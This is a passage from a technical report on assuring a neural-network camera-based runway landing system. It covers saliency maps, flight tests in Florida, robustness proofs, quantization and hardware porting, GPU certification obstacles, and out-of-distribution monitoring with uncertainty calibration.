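The training does not force the extractor to use the runway. It could get useful information from the horizon, the approach lights beside the runway, or a road parallel to it, since parallel lines share a vanishing point. If the network relied on a feature that other airfields lack, it could score well in tests and fail elsewhere. The team used two methods to find out which parts of the image mattered.

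In the first, a program blurs a square of 8 by 8 pixels, runs the network on the altered image, and converts the output into the aircraft's pose. It then moves the square and repeats this, about 12,500 times for each image of 128 by 128 pixels. Colouring each position by how much the pose changed produces a heatmap called a saliency map. The team made separate maps for glide slope, sideways deviation, distance and height.

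The maps cover one approach each at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the pose changed most when the square covered the runway's corners, its lines or the horizon, and little when it covered other areas. At Buochs, the corners mattered less as the aircraft got closer, and the area around the runway mattered more.

The team had designed the six outputs to avoid depending on the corners, but the corners still influenced the network, so a tree that hides one could disturb the estimate. Relying on the horizon makes sense because the sidelines of a level runway appear to meet there, but haze can hide the horizon while the runway is still in sight. The three approaches do not show how the network would cope with that.

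The second method blurs whole parts of the scene and follows the errors through an approach. The team compared the original images with versions in which they had blurred everything, only the runway, or everything except the runway. If the network relies mainly on the runway, blurring it should do nearly as much damage as blurring the whole image, and blurring the background should do little. The results mostly followed this pattern, with exceptions that the team marked for further examination:

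| Approach | Output | Time before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brno | Glide slope | 34 to 26 seconds |
| Buochs | Glide slope | 90 to 75 seconds |
| Buochs | Sideways deviation | 53 to 43 seconds |
| Valkaria | Glide slope | 58 to 38 seconds |

The period at Valkaria is about a third of the plotted approach. Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain any of these exceptions.

The team blurred the images instead of painting over parts of them because a black patch would look even less like anything in the training set. Blurred images are still unusual, so some of the change in the output may come from that and not from the missing information.

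All three approaches were also to runways the network had trained on. Maps for the excluded runways would have been more useful, because the network did worst on those runways and the team suspected it had memorized features of familiar ones.

### What explanations can and cannot establish

In CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues survey explanation methods, including saliency maps, and ask which gaps in learning assurance these methods could fill. They note that people use "explainability" and "interpretability" in many, sometimes conflicting, senses. They distinguish methods that explain a whole system from methods that explain a single output. As Balduzzi and colleagues summarize the results, explanations have two main uses. They can help show that developers identified the operating space correctly, and they can help engineers, certifiers and pilots interpret individual outputs.

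CoDANN II's traffic detection example includes a traffic cone mistaken for a helicopter. This would count as one false detection in a test score, but a saliency map could help show the developers what to correct. If the map highlighted the cone, they might add images of cones and similar objects to the training set. If it highlighted the background, they might suspect that helicopters in the training images appeared too often against similar scenery.

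A reassuring map is weaker evidence than an alarming one. A network could respond only to the runway's edges and still misjudge the angle between them by two degrees, and its map would look as good as an accurate network's. Blurring one small area at a time can also miss a feature the network depends on. If the network can get the same information from either the horizon or a parallel road, blurring only one of them may not change its output. Each map also describes a single image, so it cannot rule out different behaviour on the next. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that these methods provide evidence that the network uses the right features, but not certainty about new images.

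### The Florida flights

On 31 March 2021 the team flew the landing system in an experimental Cessna 182, with the camera under the right wing. A pilot from Avidyne, an avionics company that worked with Daedalean, flew the aircraft, and the team invited two FAA staff on board to watch the guidance on a tablet. The team asked them to check whether the drawn outlines matched the runway, how far away the system found the runway, whether it then lost track of the runway, and whether the guidance seemed reasonable.

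The tested system differed from the intended product. Its computer was slower, and the monitor meant to reject unfamiliar images was switched off because it was unfinished. The system also gave guidance all the way to touchdown, although the team evaluated this guidance only down to 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
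| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Midday |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Midday |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Evening |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Evening |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | One on each flight |

The midday flight had clear weather with scattered clouds. On the first approach, to the most familiar runway, guidance began at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3° of the track from satellite positioning (GPS) for most of the way. The team had no better reference than GPS, which they assumed was accurate to 10 metres. A 10-metre height error changes the measured glide slope deviation by about 0.1° at the far end of the operating range and almost 0.4° at the near end, so the comparison could reveal only large errors in the guidance.

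The pilot turned sharply on some approaches to try to make the system lose the runway, and it did so for a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues blame the slow computer, which could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one image in eight. In between, the software used the rotation of the image to estimate where the runway should be. They expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, but the flights did not test this. Daedalean's publicity was less precise. According to Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021), the pilot tried to break the system with sharp manoeuvres and "VLS won".

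At Vero Beach, which has parallel runways, the system failed to track the intended runway on two of the four midday approaches because another runway came into view first. Between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which together looked like a runway and its ends.

The evening flight began with the sun shining into the camera and ended after sunset. The system performed well on the three approaches to the other new runway at Vero Beach, except that it slightly underestimated distance and height on the first because the runway's width in the database was slightly wrong. At Sebastian, guidance began at 1.4 nautical miles on the first approach and later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out. That left between 0.7 and 1.1 nautical miles of guidance, compared with 1.7 over the full operating range.

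The system never detected the runway on the final landing at Melbourne, when the light was well below its operating limit. The FAA pilots may have been referring to this landing when they remarked that the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the view from the cockpit.

### Conflicting records of the flights

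The summary of the FAA report counts 18 approaches, while its appendix lists 11 for the first flight and 9 for the second. The totals agree if the appendix includes the two final landings. The appendix probably swaps the flights, because the main text gives 8 approaches and a landing for the first flight and 10 approaches and a landing for the second. The main text also reports problems on approaches 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the first flight, and the appendix lists problems on the same four approaches under the second. Some of the runway names in the appendix still do not fit when the flights are switched back.

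A more serious conflict concerns approaches 6 and 8, the two at Vero Beach where the system failed to track the intended runway. In the main text, Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system detected its high uncertainty and gave no guidance. In the appendix, they write that it tracked something outside the runway on approach 6 and gave erroneous guidance, and that approach 8 was similar. The difference matters because wrong guidance could mislead a pilot, who would land by eye as usual if the system gave none. The team recorded the camera images and the system's outputs, so it should be able to check which account is right.

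The appendix also contains problems that the main text omits. Taken together, its captions describe these:

| Problem | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Lost the runway for a short time | 3 |
| Tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance | 2 |
| Failed to track the intended runway and gave no guidance | 1 |
| Wrong height and distance because of the runway database | 2 |

### What 18 approaches can show

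The flights showed that the complete system could work in the air, including at an airport not in its training data. They also exposed faults that tests on single images would have missed. Image tests of the extractor start with a runway someone has already selected, so they cannot reveal confusion between parallel runways, a wrong width in the database or a runway lost in a turn.

The campaign was far too small to measure reliability. On three of the 18 approaches, the system never tracked the intended runway correctly. If the approaches were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 4% to 41%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure. The approaches were not really independent, though, since they took place on one day in one part of Florida, and both new runways were at the same airport.

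The failure rate was also measured on a prototype that lacked the monitor. Adding the monitor and a display on which the pilot confirms the runway might have prevented some of the failures, but confirming that would require further flights.

The flights provide limited evidence that the system can back up satellite navigation, one of the project's goals. The system used GPS messages to help select the runway before each landing began, but not for the guidance that followed. The flights therefore demonstrated camera-based guidance but not a complete approach without GPS.

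### Proofs of robustness

Flights and image tests examine individual cases. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a chosen region, including inputs that nobody has tested. A common property to prove is robustness, which means that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output:

|*f̂*(*x*′) − *f̂*(*x*)| ≤ *τ* whenever |*xᵢ*′ − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

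Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is any altered version, and *i* indexes the individual numbers in the input, such as pixel values. The developer chooses *ε*, the largest change to each number, and *τ*, the largest acceptable change in the output.

One way to prove such a property is to pass ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose input *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1, and input *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit in the network computes *a* + *b*, which must be between 1.3 and 1.7. Another computes *a* − *b*, which must be between 0.3 and 0.7. If the next unit subtracts the second result from the first, the ranges give bounds of 0.6 and 1.4 for its output. If every value within those bounds is acceptable, the property is proved for every combination of *a* and *b*.

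The true range is only 0.8 to 1.2, because the final result is always 2*b*. The calculation gave a wider range because it did not account for both units using the same *a*. In a network with many layers, such overestimates can accumulate until the range is too wide to prove anything. A verification tool can divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again, or use more exact methods, but both take more computing time.

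EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied such methods in a project called Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA) and reported the results in April 2023. Like the CoDANN studies, the project ran under an Innovation Partnership Contract. It examined a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. The partners used formal methods, supported by statistics, to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. One intended behaviour might be that signs of greater wear never increase the estimated life.

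EASA's guidance foresees using formal methods to provide evidence in learning process management and inference model verification, and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite ForMuLA as an example. The project demonstrated how to produce such evidence, but it did not prove that the network is right about every bearing. The stakes were also lower than in a landing, since maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates.

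A proof of robustness does not establish accuracy, because a network that placed every runway two degrees too far to the left could still be robust. To prove accuracy, a developer needs to know the right answer throughout the region, not just at the tested points. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presents a method for networks that approximate a function with a few well-defined inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Where the proof succeeds, the developer has a guarantee that the error stays below the threshold even for unseen inputs, without relying on statistics.

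This depends on having few inputs. With ten intervals per input, a network with three inputs has 1,000 regions. The runway extractor has 49,152 inputs, one for each of three colours in each pixel, so the number of regions would have more than 49,000 digits. The runway detector takes the full camera image, which has about 37 million inputs. Nobody could write a formula for the right answer in either case, which is why neural networks were used.

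The region's shape is also a problem. Many verification tools use a separate range for each input, but inputs in service are often related, so the ranges include combinations that never occur. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, proposes approximating the operating conditions with a convex hull, roughly the shape a sheet would take if stretched around the permitted points. Current tools can use this shape directly, and Liu reports that it worked on industrial-scale aerospace networks. For images, even a tight hull around real photographs would contain blends of different scenes that no camera could capture.

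EASA listed scalability as an unsolved challenge for ForMuLA and called for more research on models with many inputs. It intended to use the results in its research project on approving machine learning, which it had launched in May 2022. For that project, EASA chose three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, collision avoidance for drones, and inspecting aircraft parts from images.

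Balduzzi and colleagues did not prove any robustness properties for the landing system, though they list sensitivity to small disturbances among the properties that a full process would study. A proof for the extractor could start with a narrow question, such as whether the estimated sideline angle stays within half a degree when one photograph is darkened by up to 10%. Only brightness would vary, so the number of pixels would matter much less, but the proof would still have to follow the change through all four networks. It would cover only that photograph, and real dusk changes shadows and contrast as well as brightness.

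## Moving the trained network to aircraft hardware

The inference model runs on different software and a different chip from the trained network, and developers have often simplified it. Any of these changes can alter the outputs, so measurements made on the training computer may not hold on the aircraft.

### Two computing environments

Cima and colleagues distinguish the learning environment, where developers train the network, from the inference environment on the aircraft. The learning environment is usually a group of computers with graphics processors (GPUs), sometimes rented from a cloud provider. It processes huge numbers of images and has no deadlines. The inference environment only has to compute outputs, but must do so on time and within the aircraft's limits on weight and power. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, said that the company's electronics weighed about four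 kilograms and drew 200 watts (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

A network is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, but the software and the chip determine how a computer carries them out. Cima and colleagues note that developers see differences even when they move a network between TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular training programs. The learning environment is also hard to verify. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python ones, and it relied on drivers whose code the chip makers keep secret.

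### Exporting the network

Developers usually export the network to a neutral file format, such as Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), which the aircraft's software can read. The training software and the aircraft's software may implement the same operation differently. For example, many image networks slide a small grid of weights across the picture. At the border, part of the grid has no pixels under it, and the two programs may fill in the missing values differently.

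The export also removes functions used only in training and changes others. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, must be off in flight. Cima and colleagues suggest converting the exported network back and comparing it with the original. This would reveal damage to the network's structure but not differences in how the two computers execute the network.

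### Rounding to 8 bits

Networks normally train with 32-bit numbers. Storing them as 8-bit integers, which is called quantization, takes a quarter of the memory and allows faster arithmetic on many chips. The developer chooses a range from *α* to *β* and divides it into equal steps of size

*s* = (*β* − *α*) / (2⁸ − 1).

Each value then moves to the nearest of 256 levels.

An invented example shows how this could affect a landing. An aircraft is 200 metres above a runway and two nautical miles away from it. The runway is 23 metres wide and 1,000 metres long. A network predicts its four corners in a small crop of the camera image, where the near end is 23.0 pixels wide, the far end is 18.1 pixels wide, and the two ends are 42.6 pixels apart vertically. For a level camera pointing in the runway's direction, the height is

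*h* = *w* × *v* / (*a* − *b*),

where *w* is the runway's real width, *v* is the vertical distance between the ends in the image, and *a* and *b* are the widths of the near and far ends in the image. This gives 23 × 42.6 / 4.9, or 200 metres.

Suppose the near right corner is 75.26 pixels from the left of the crop. With a range of 0 to 127.5 pixels, the step is 0.5 pixels, so the corner is rounded to 75.5. This makes the near end 23.24 pixels wide and lowers the computed height to 191 metres. The computed distance, which is inversely proportional to *a*, falls by about 40 metres. If rounding moved all four corners sideways by a quarter of a pixel in the worst directions, the computed height could be as low as 166 metres or as high as 251.

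The runway extractor in the FAA project outputs angles instead of corners, but rounding would have a similar effect. The angle between the sidelines ranges from 0° to 180°, so 8 bits would give steps of about 0.7°. An error of half a step would change the computed height in this example by about 11 metres. The effect shrinks as the aircraft approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, within a kilometre of the runway, the computed distance, height and glide slope were very robust to errors in the six outputs if the aircraft was aligned with the runway.

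Developers can keep the final outputs in higher precision, but rounding inside the network can still shift them. Rounding the weights is a particular concern because it changes the network permanently. The network may then make similar errors on similar images, and smoothing over successive images would not remove them.

Static quantization creates another risk because developers set the ranges from the values they observe when they run sample images through the network. If a brighter scene in flight produces a larger value, the software cuts it off at the top of the range, which can cause a much larger error than rounding. The sample images therefore have to represent the operating space, just as the training images do. Dynamic quantization avoids this by calculating new ranges for each image, but it takes extra time in flight. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training, so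 that the network adapts to it and any loss of accuracy appears before verification begins.

### Pruning, merging and compiling

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to contribute least. Developers typically score the parts, remove the lowest-scoring ones, train the remainder further, and repeat. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment by Hao Li and colleagues, who removed about 30% of the calculations from image-classification networks. One network's error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. But the error rate does not show whether the pruned network makes mistakes on the same images as the original.

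A smaller network is easier to analyse and may generalize better. Cima and colleagues compare pruning to removing dead code (code that can never run), but leave open whether the comparison would be acceptable under DO-178C. It seems weak, because removing dead code does not change what a program does.

Merging operations is less risky. If a network multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3, the software can multiply it by 6 instead. The software can also carry out several steps together without storing the intermediate results. Neither change alters the mathematical function, and a developer may be able to prove this.

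A compiler then turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. It may have several ways to carry out the same operation, and tuning software often picks one by timing them. Mathematically equivalent methods can give different results because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A parallel processor splits long sums among many cores, so it may add numbers in a different order than the training computer did, and on some chips the order can change from one run to the next. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they make it hard to require identical outputs.

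### Proving that a property survives, or measuring again

A developer can try to prove that the conversion preserves the properties already verified. Ideally, the trained network and the converted inference model give the same output for every image. A weaker condition is that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance *ε*. If the trained network's average distance from the right answer is at most *E*, the inference model's is at most *E* + *ε*. The developer has to derive *ε* from the accuracy the aircraft needs, since a difference of a quarter of a pixel can mean 9 metres of height.

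Such a proof covers every image, and it may take little effort for simple changes like merging operations. It is much harder after pruning, and rounding usually makes identical outputs impossible. Developers could instead show only that the two versions agree on average, but that would allow large differences on rare images. The proof also carries over only what the developer established on the training computer, where the measurements themselves may be unreliable.

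DO-178C has rules for a similar problem with conventional tools. Developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it may have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for that use. Software that trains a network produces part of the airborne system, so it could fall into the most demanding category. Cima and colleagues concede that the training software might be impossible to qualify.

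Developers can instead repeat the verification on the aircraft's computer. A statistical bound from held-out images does not depend on how they produced the network, so they can calculate it directly for the inference model. They then do not have to prove that the training software and every conversion were correct.

The time needed for testing depends on the network's speed. If the runway extractor took 5 milliseconds per image, the limit in the landing system's requirements, it could process a million test images in about 83 minutes. The runway detector processed one image every 1.4 seconds in the Florida flights, and at that rate a million images would take about 16 days. Developers would also have to assess whether to repeat the tests whenever they changed the network, the compiler or the chip. Proofs that the trained network is robust would not automatically apply to the version on the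 aircraft hardware either.

Repeating the measurements can miss a conversion error that affects only rare images. The results also apply in flight only if the chip behaves the same way there as in the laboratory.

Cima and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Developers would include rounding and pruning in the original training where possible, verify the trained network, and analyse the effect of each later conversion. They would then use the aircraft's computer to measure any property they could not carry over with enough confidence. This division of work is sensible because the strongest evidence then concerns the version used in flight.

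### What the landing project did

The FAA project team used Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, to convert the networks from TensorFlow. They made only basic optimizations, such as tuning, and avoided the riskiest conversions by not quantizing or pruning the networks.

The networks ran on a commercial computer with an AMD graphics processor and the Linux operating system. Balduzzi and colleagues state that neither the hardware nor the software was meant to satisfy the aviation standards, and that they did not use production hardware because they lacked time. The flights therefore did not test the networks on the kind of computer a certified product would need.

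Once the networks were installed on this computer, the team's procedure was to run them on the development images again and check for significant differences from the original networks. Balduzzi and colleagues do not report the differences or define "significant". The check also could not measure accuracy independently, because it had no test set.

Their account of timing is also incomplete. They write that every component has a constant execution time. The detector, for instance, performs the same calculations however many runways are in view, but those calculations can take longer when a chip slows down to avoid overheating or waits for memory. They also write that the networks did not need quantization or pruning to run in real time on the development computer. The detector ran much slower than real time in Florida, so the claim may refer to newer hardware.

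### Whether graphics processors can meet the guidance

Appendix B of CoDANN II, unpublished until January 2024, assesses graphics processors against two sets of EASA guidance. AMC 20-152A covers electronic hardware, including commercial chips, and AMC 20-193 covers processors with several cores. The appendix gives Daedalean's reasons for preferring field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a developer can configure. This is the company's argument for its own choice, not an EASA ruling.

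Daedalean estimated that its products needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera. Ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow for this, according to Cima and colleagues, though they could run conventional software such as the tracker. Graphics processors were fast enough, but Daedalean found problems with five objectives in AMC 20-152A:

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Problem with graphics processors |
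|---|---|---|
| COTS-2 | Obtain the chip's documentation and, for critical uses, consider its maturity | Makers replace designs within a few years and keep the manuals secret |
| COTS-3 | Show that the chip is reliable if used outside the maker's limits | Extreme temperatures can cause errors or change the timing |
| COTS-4 | Propose a way to assure built-in code that the maker has not qualified | One AMD design contains about 650 kilobytes of secret code, which controls power and scheduling, among other things |
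| COTS-5 | Assess the chip's known faults | Makers rarely publish them for high-end chips |
| COTS-7 | Verify how the system uses the chip and, for critical uses, show that unused functions do no harm | Daedalean could not get enough information about the interface between hardware and software |

Daedalean had tried to solve the documentation problem itself. It worked out how one open-source driver operated and partly adapted it, but could not get the information needed to finish, even after signing the necessary legal agreements. The company suspected that chip makers left some functions undocumented to avoid patent lawsuits. It expected little to change, because aviation buys too few chips to influence the makers.

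Timing is the main difficulty under AMC 20-193. Engineers need to know a task's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take, because late guidance may be useless. The landing camera takes an image every 167 milliseconds, so the system would fall behind if a network usually needed 120 milliseconds but sometimes took 180. Even after measuring a thousand runs, engineers could not rule out a slower one.

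The guidance assumes that software stays on the cores assigned to it at start-up. A graphics processor instead distributes thousands of small tasks among its cores while it runs, using methods that the makers keep secret. The cores share memory, so one task can delay another. The graphics processor can also slow the main processor by competing for its memory. Two chips sold as the same product may differ in timing, because makers disable faulty regions and data then take different routes around them.

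Daedalean describes several mitigations. The small tasks mostly run the same program on different parts of an image, nearly in step, so engineers could measure a few simple programs thoroughly and build a model of their timing. They could choose the compiled version of each operation during development instead of letting the software choose at run time, although a person probably could not review the resulting code. Separate groups of cores might be isolated well enough to meet the partitioning rules, and extra hardware outside the graphics processor could limit the processor's use of main memory.

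The appendix does not test any of these measures. Daedalean concludes that meeting AMC 20-193 is possible but "a hard problem to solve", and that missing documentation may be an insurmountable obstacle. The missing documentation is the more serious problem, because a timing model based on measurements could be wrong if a hidden scheduler behaved differently in conditions nobody had measured.

FPGAs and custom chips give developers more control over memory and timing, but developers have to design and verify more of the circuits themselves, as well as the compiler that translates the network into the chip's instructions. They may also need 8-bit arithmetic to make the network fast enough, which brings back the problem of rounding.

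### Hardware offered for certification

Some suppliers now offer what Daedalean could not obtain. Military Embedded Systems reports that CoreAVI, a graphics software company, sells a module with an AMD E9171 graphics processor, screened for a wider temperature range and supplied with certification evidence for DAL A. Lynx's *CoreSuite 2.0* (2025) includes a graphics driver for safety-critical systems and a library that imports and runs trained networks. For ordinary processors, Intel (2022) offers customers confidential data to support certification under AMC 20-152A. But according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Future of Avionics*, makers of these processors may still withhold details of how the cores share fast memory, which makes it harder to rule out delays.

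These products weaken Daedalean's argument that chip suppliers have no reason to serve aviation. But the descriptions come from the suppliers or repeat their claims, and "certifiable" software still has to pass certification as part of a particular system. An applicant would also have to measure its own network's accuracy on the chip and establish the network's worst-case execution time.

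## Detecting untrustworthy inputs and outputs in flight

The statistical guarantees for a network cover only images from its operating space. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the network could behave in any way on other images, so a runtime monitor has to detect them in flight and withhold guidance. Each of the landing system's two networks needs its own monitor because their inputs differ. For example, a road through a field is a normal part of a full camera image, but a crop showing only the road is outside the runway extractor's operating space.

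### Kinds of check

The simplest check compares measured conditions with written limits. In the landing system's design, conventional software takes a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted distances, heights and angles. The system is meant to back up satellite navigation, but during an outage the check would have only the inertial sensors, whose position estimates drift.

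Other checks measure properties of the image. Cima and colleagues define brightness as the average intensity of the pixels and contrast as the standard deviation of their grey levels. The sample requirements for the runway extractor include a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5. Software can also measure parts of an image separately, which helps when glare from the sun obscures one corner. Cima and colleagues caution against relying on corrected images. Software can brighten a dark photograph until its average intensity is within limits, but the result may still lack detail, and the checks may not measure the property that is now abnormal.

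Brightness and contrast don't capture everything in a picture, so CoDANN I also proposed a learned "distribution discriminator". One candidate is an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the image into a few numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. If developers train it only on runway crops, it should rebuild a car park badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a sign that the image is unusual. But the compression may discard whatever made an image unusual, so a small difference does not prove that the image is normal.

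A monitor can also check whether outputs are consistent over time. The landing system's Kalman filter predicts the aircraft's pose before each new estimate arrives, and Balduzzi and colleagues suggest monitoring the difference between the two. An aircraft descending at 3 metres a second loses half a metre of altitude between images, so a 40-metre jump in the estimate must be an error. This works for isolated glitches, but Cima and colleagues point out that a network can also be weak across a whole region of its operating space. It then makes similar errors on many successive images, which the check can miss because they are consistent with each other.

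### The landing system's detector

Balduzzi and colleagues tested one learned check on the runway extractor. The check needs no additional network because it uses the uncertainties the extractor already outputs. The system combines the predictions of the extractor's four networks into a 6-by-6 covariance matrix *V*. The diagonal entries are the variances of the six numbers that describe the runway, and the other entries measure how their errors are related. The entries grow when the networks predict large errors or disagree with each other.

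The software first divides each entry by its typical size, so that it can compare pixels with degrees. It then reduces the matrix to a single score:

score(*x*) = ‖ *Vᵢⱼ* / (*σ̄ᵢ* *σ̄ⱼ*) ‖,

where *σ̄ᵢ*² is the average variance predicted for output *i* over the training images. The bars stand for a matrix norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. In the test, this was the 2-norm, which equals the largest scaled variance if the errors are unrelated. For example, if the predicted standard deviation of the angle between the sidelines is three times its typical value and the other five are typical, the score is 9. The monitor rejects any crop whose score exceeds a threshold.

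The team tested the monitor on the validation images and a set of false detections, which were crops without a runway that the runway detector had proposed during flights. The two groups' scores were clearly separated. Balduzzi and colleagues report precision and recall for three thresholds, expressed as multiples of the 99th percentile of the training scores. Recall rises with the threshold, so it must be the share of runway crops that the monitor accepts. Precision is then the share of accepted crops that contain a runway. The last two columns below follow from these figures.

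| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Runway crops rejected, per 1,000 | False detections accepted, per 1,000 runway crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% | 47 | 9 |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% | 36 | 14 |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% | 9 | 140 |

Balduzzi and colleagues do not state how many false detections they tested, so their figures do not show what share got past the monitor. At the chosen threshold, the share would be 1.4% if there were as many false detections as runway crops, and 14% if there were a tenth as many.

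In all the mistakes that Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate, the monitor rejected a real runway. They show no examples of the more dangerous mistake, accepting a false detection. The rejected runways were at the edge of the operating conditions because they were very far away, very close or hard to see. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the score can lead the monitor to reject an image merely because it is difficult. They write that a score based only on disagreement between the networks would be an alternative, but they did not compare the two.

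Balduzzi and colleagues also recommend testing such monitors on approaches outside the operating conditions and on images with optical defects, but they report results only for false detections. These results show that the monitor can tell runways from other things, but they don't show whether it would detect fog or a dirty lens. The researchers did not evaluate a monitor for the runway detector.

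### Choosing the threshold

The team chose a threshold of 0.66 because it maximized the product of precision and recall. This threshold would reject about 19 of the 540 images in an approach, compared with about 25 at 0.60 and about 5 at 1.06. These counts are averages, and far more images could be rejected on a hazy approach. If the 19 rejected images were scattered, the Kalman filter could bridge the gaps. But images of distant runways are among the most likely to be rejected, so many of the 19 could come at the start of the approach and delay guidance by up to three seconds.

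Whether 0.66 is the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.66 accepts 11 more runway crops per 1,000 and 5 more false detections. Raising it again to 1.06 accepts another 27 runway crops and about 127 more false detections. Suppose that one accepted false detection does as much harm as *c* rejected runway crops. Then 0.66 is the best of the three thresholds only if *c* is between about 0.2 and 2.2.

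That may be reasonable for pilot assistance, because the pilot sees a picture of the supposed runway before selecting it and can land by eye if guidance is missing. In an autonomous aircraft, a rejected runway might mean another attempt at landing, whereas undetected wrong guidance could cause a crash. So *c* would be much higher than 2.2, and the developer should choose a threshold of 0.60 or lower. The calculation would also need a realistic ratio of runways to false detections, which may differ greatly from the ratio in the test.

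### Predicted uncertainty and its two sources

The detector depends on the predicted uncertainty being high when the network is likely to be wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a difficult image, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. Collecting more images can reduce only the epistemic part.

Each of the four networks learns to predict the aleatoric part of the uncertainty through the training loss. The networks cannot learn the epistemic part this way, because the training set has no examples of the kinds of data missing from it, so the system uses disagreement between the networks as a substitute. Cima and colleagues caution that a learned uncertainty estimate is meaningful only for inputs from the operating space. The detector therefore depends heavily on disagreement between the networks to recognize inputs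 from outside that space.

Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as predicted. For instance, when a network classifies images with 70% confidence, it should be wrong about 30% of the time. Cima and colleagues cite research that found that neural networks were fairly well calibrated in 2005, but that later and larger ones were much less so.

### How the team tested calibration

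Balduzzi and colleagues compared the normalized errors with a standard normal distribution on both the training and validation images, for a single network and for all four combined. The histograms had roughly the right shape, but those for the combined networks were too narrow because the predicted uncertainties were too large.

Quantile plots showed that the largest errors departed from a normal distribution. These plots compare each sorted error with the value expected at its rank. Among 1,000 normalized errors, for example, the 25th smallest should be about −1.96. If the errors follow the expected distribution, the points lie on a diagonal line.

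A third test examined all six outputs together using the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*γ̂* − *γ*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*γ̂* − *γ*),

where *γ̂* contains the six estimates and *γ* the six labelled values. This measures how surprising a combination of errors is. Suppose that two outputs have errors of one standard deviation each, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both errors are in the same direction, *d*² is 1.1. If they are in opposite directions, it is 10, because that combination should be rare. For six calibrated outputs, *d*² should follow a chi-squared distribution with an average of 6 and exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time.

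On the validation images, the distances for a single network fitted this distribution well, but those for the four networks combined were too small. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system overestimates epistemic uncertainty. They suggest using more networks, rescaling the uncertainties after training, or investigating why the networks disagree so much. They judged the fit from plots and acknowledge that a full assessment would need quantitative tests.

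The network was overconfident at Brno and on the excluded runways, but the pooled results don't show this. The table gives the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation for each output, measured partway through training. Calibrated estimates would give a share of about 68%.

| Output | Random real images | Brno | Excluded runways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 88% | 89% | 49% |
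| Vanishing point, vertical | 73% | 23% | 23% |
| Inclination angle | 82% | 93% | 70% |
| Angle between the sidelines | 78% | 42% | 22% |
| Bisector angle | 84% | 96% | 78% |
| Distance to the threshold | 76% | 28% | 27% |

The same three outputs were worst affected in both places. Rescaling the predicted uncertainty would not fix the overconfidence on new runways. In the pooled validation results, the normalized errors in the sideline angle had a standard deviation of 0.65, so a correction based on them would shrink the predicted uncertainty by about a third. If the errors on the excluded runways were normally distributed around zero, the uncertainty there would need to be about 3.6 times larger, so the correction would make the overconfidence worse.

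The detector may accept a crop of a new runway because the predicted uncertainty is low, even though the estimated pose is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes out-of-distribution monitoring, which detects unfamiliar inputs, from out-of-model-scope monitoring, which detects inputs on which the model will fail. Researchers often confuse the two. Unfamiliarity predicts failure only roughly, since a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A new runway in good weather is within the landing system's operating space, so even a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would accept it.

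### Assurance of the monitor itself

A learned monitor raises the same doubts as the network it checks, because developers cannot test either one on every input. It may also fail on the same images. The landing system's score comes from the four networks it checks, so if all four are confidently wrong in the same way, the monitor accepts the image. Suppose the networks make a dangerous error on 1 image in 1,000. If the monitor's failures were unrelated to the networks' and it missed 1 in 100 of these errors, 1 image in 100,000 would produce an undetected error. If it missed half of them because it shared the networks' weaknesses, the rate would be 1 in 2,000.

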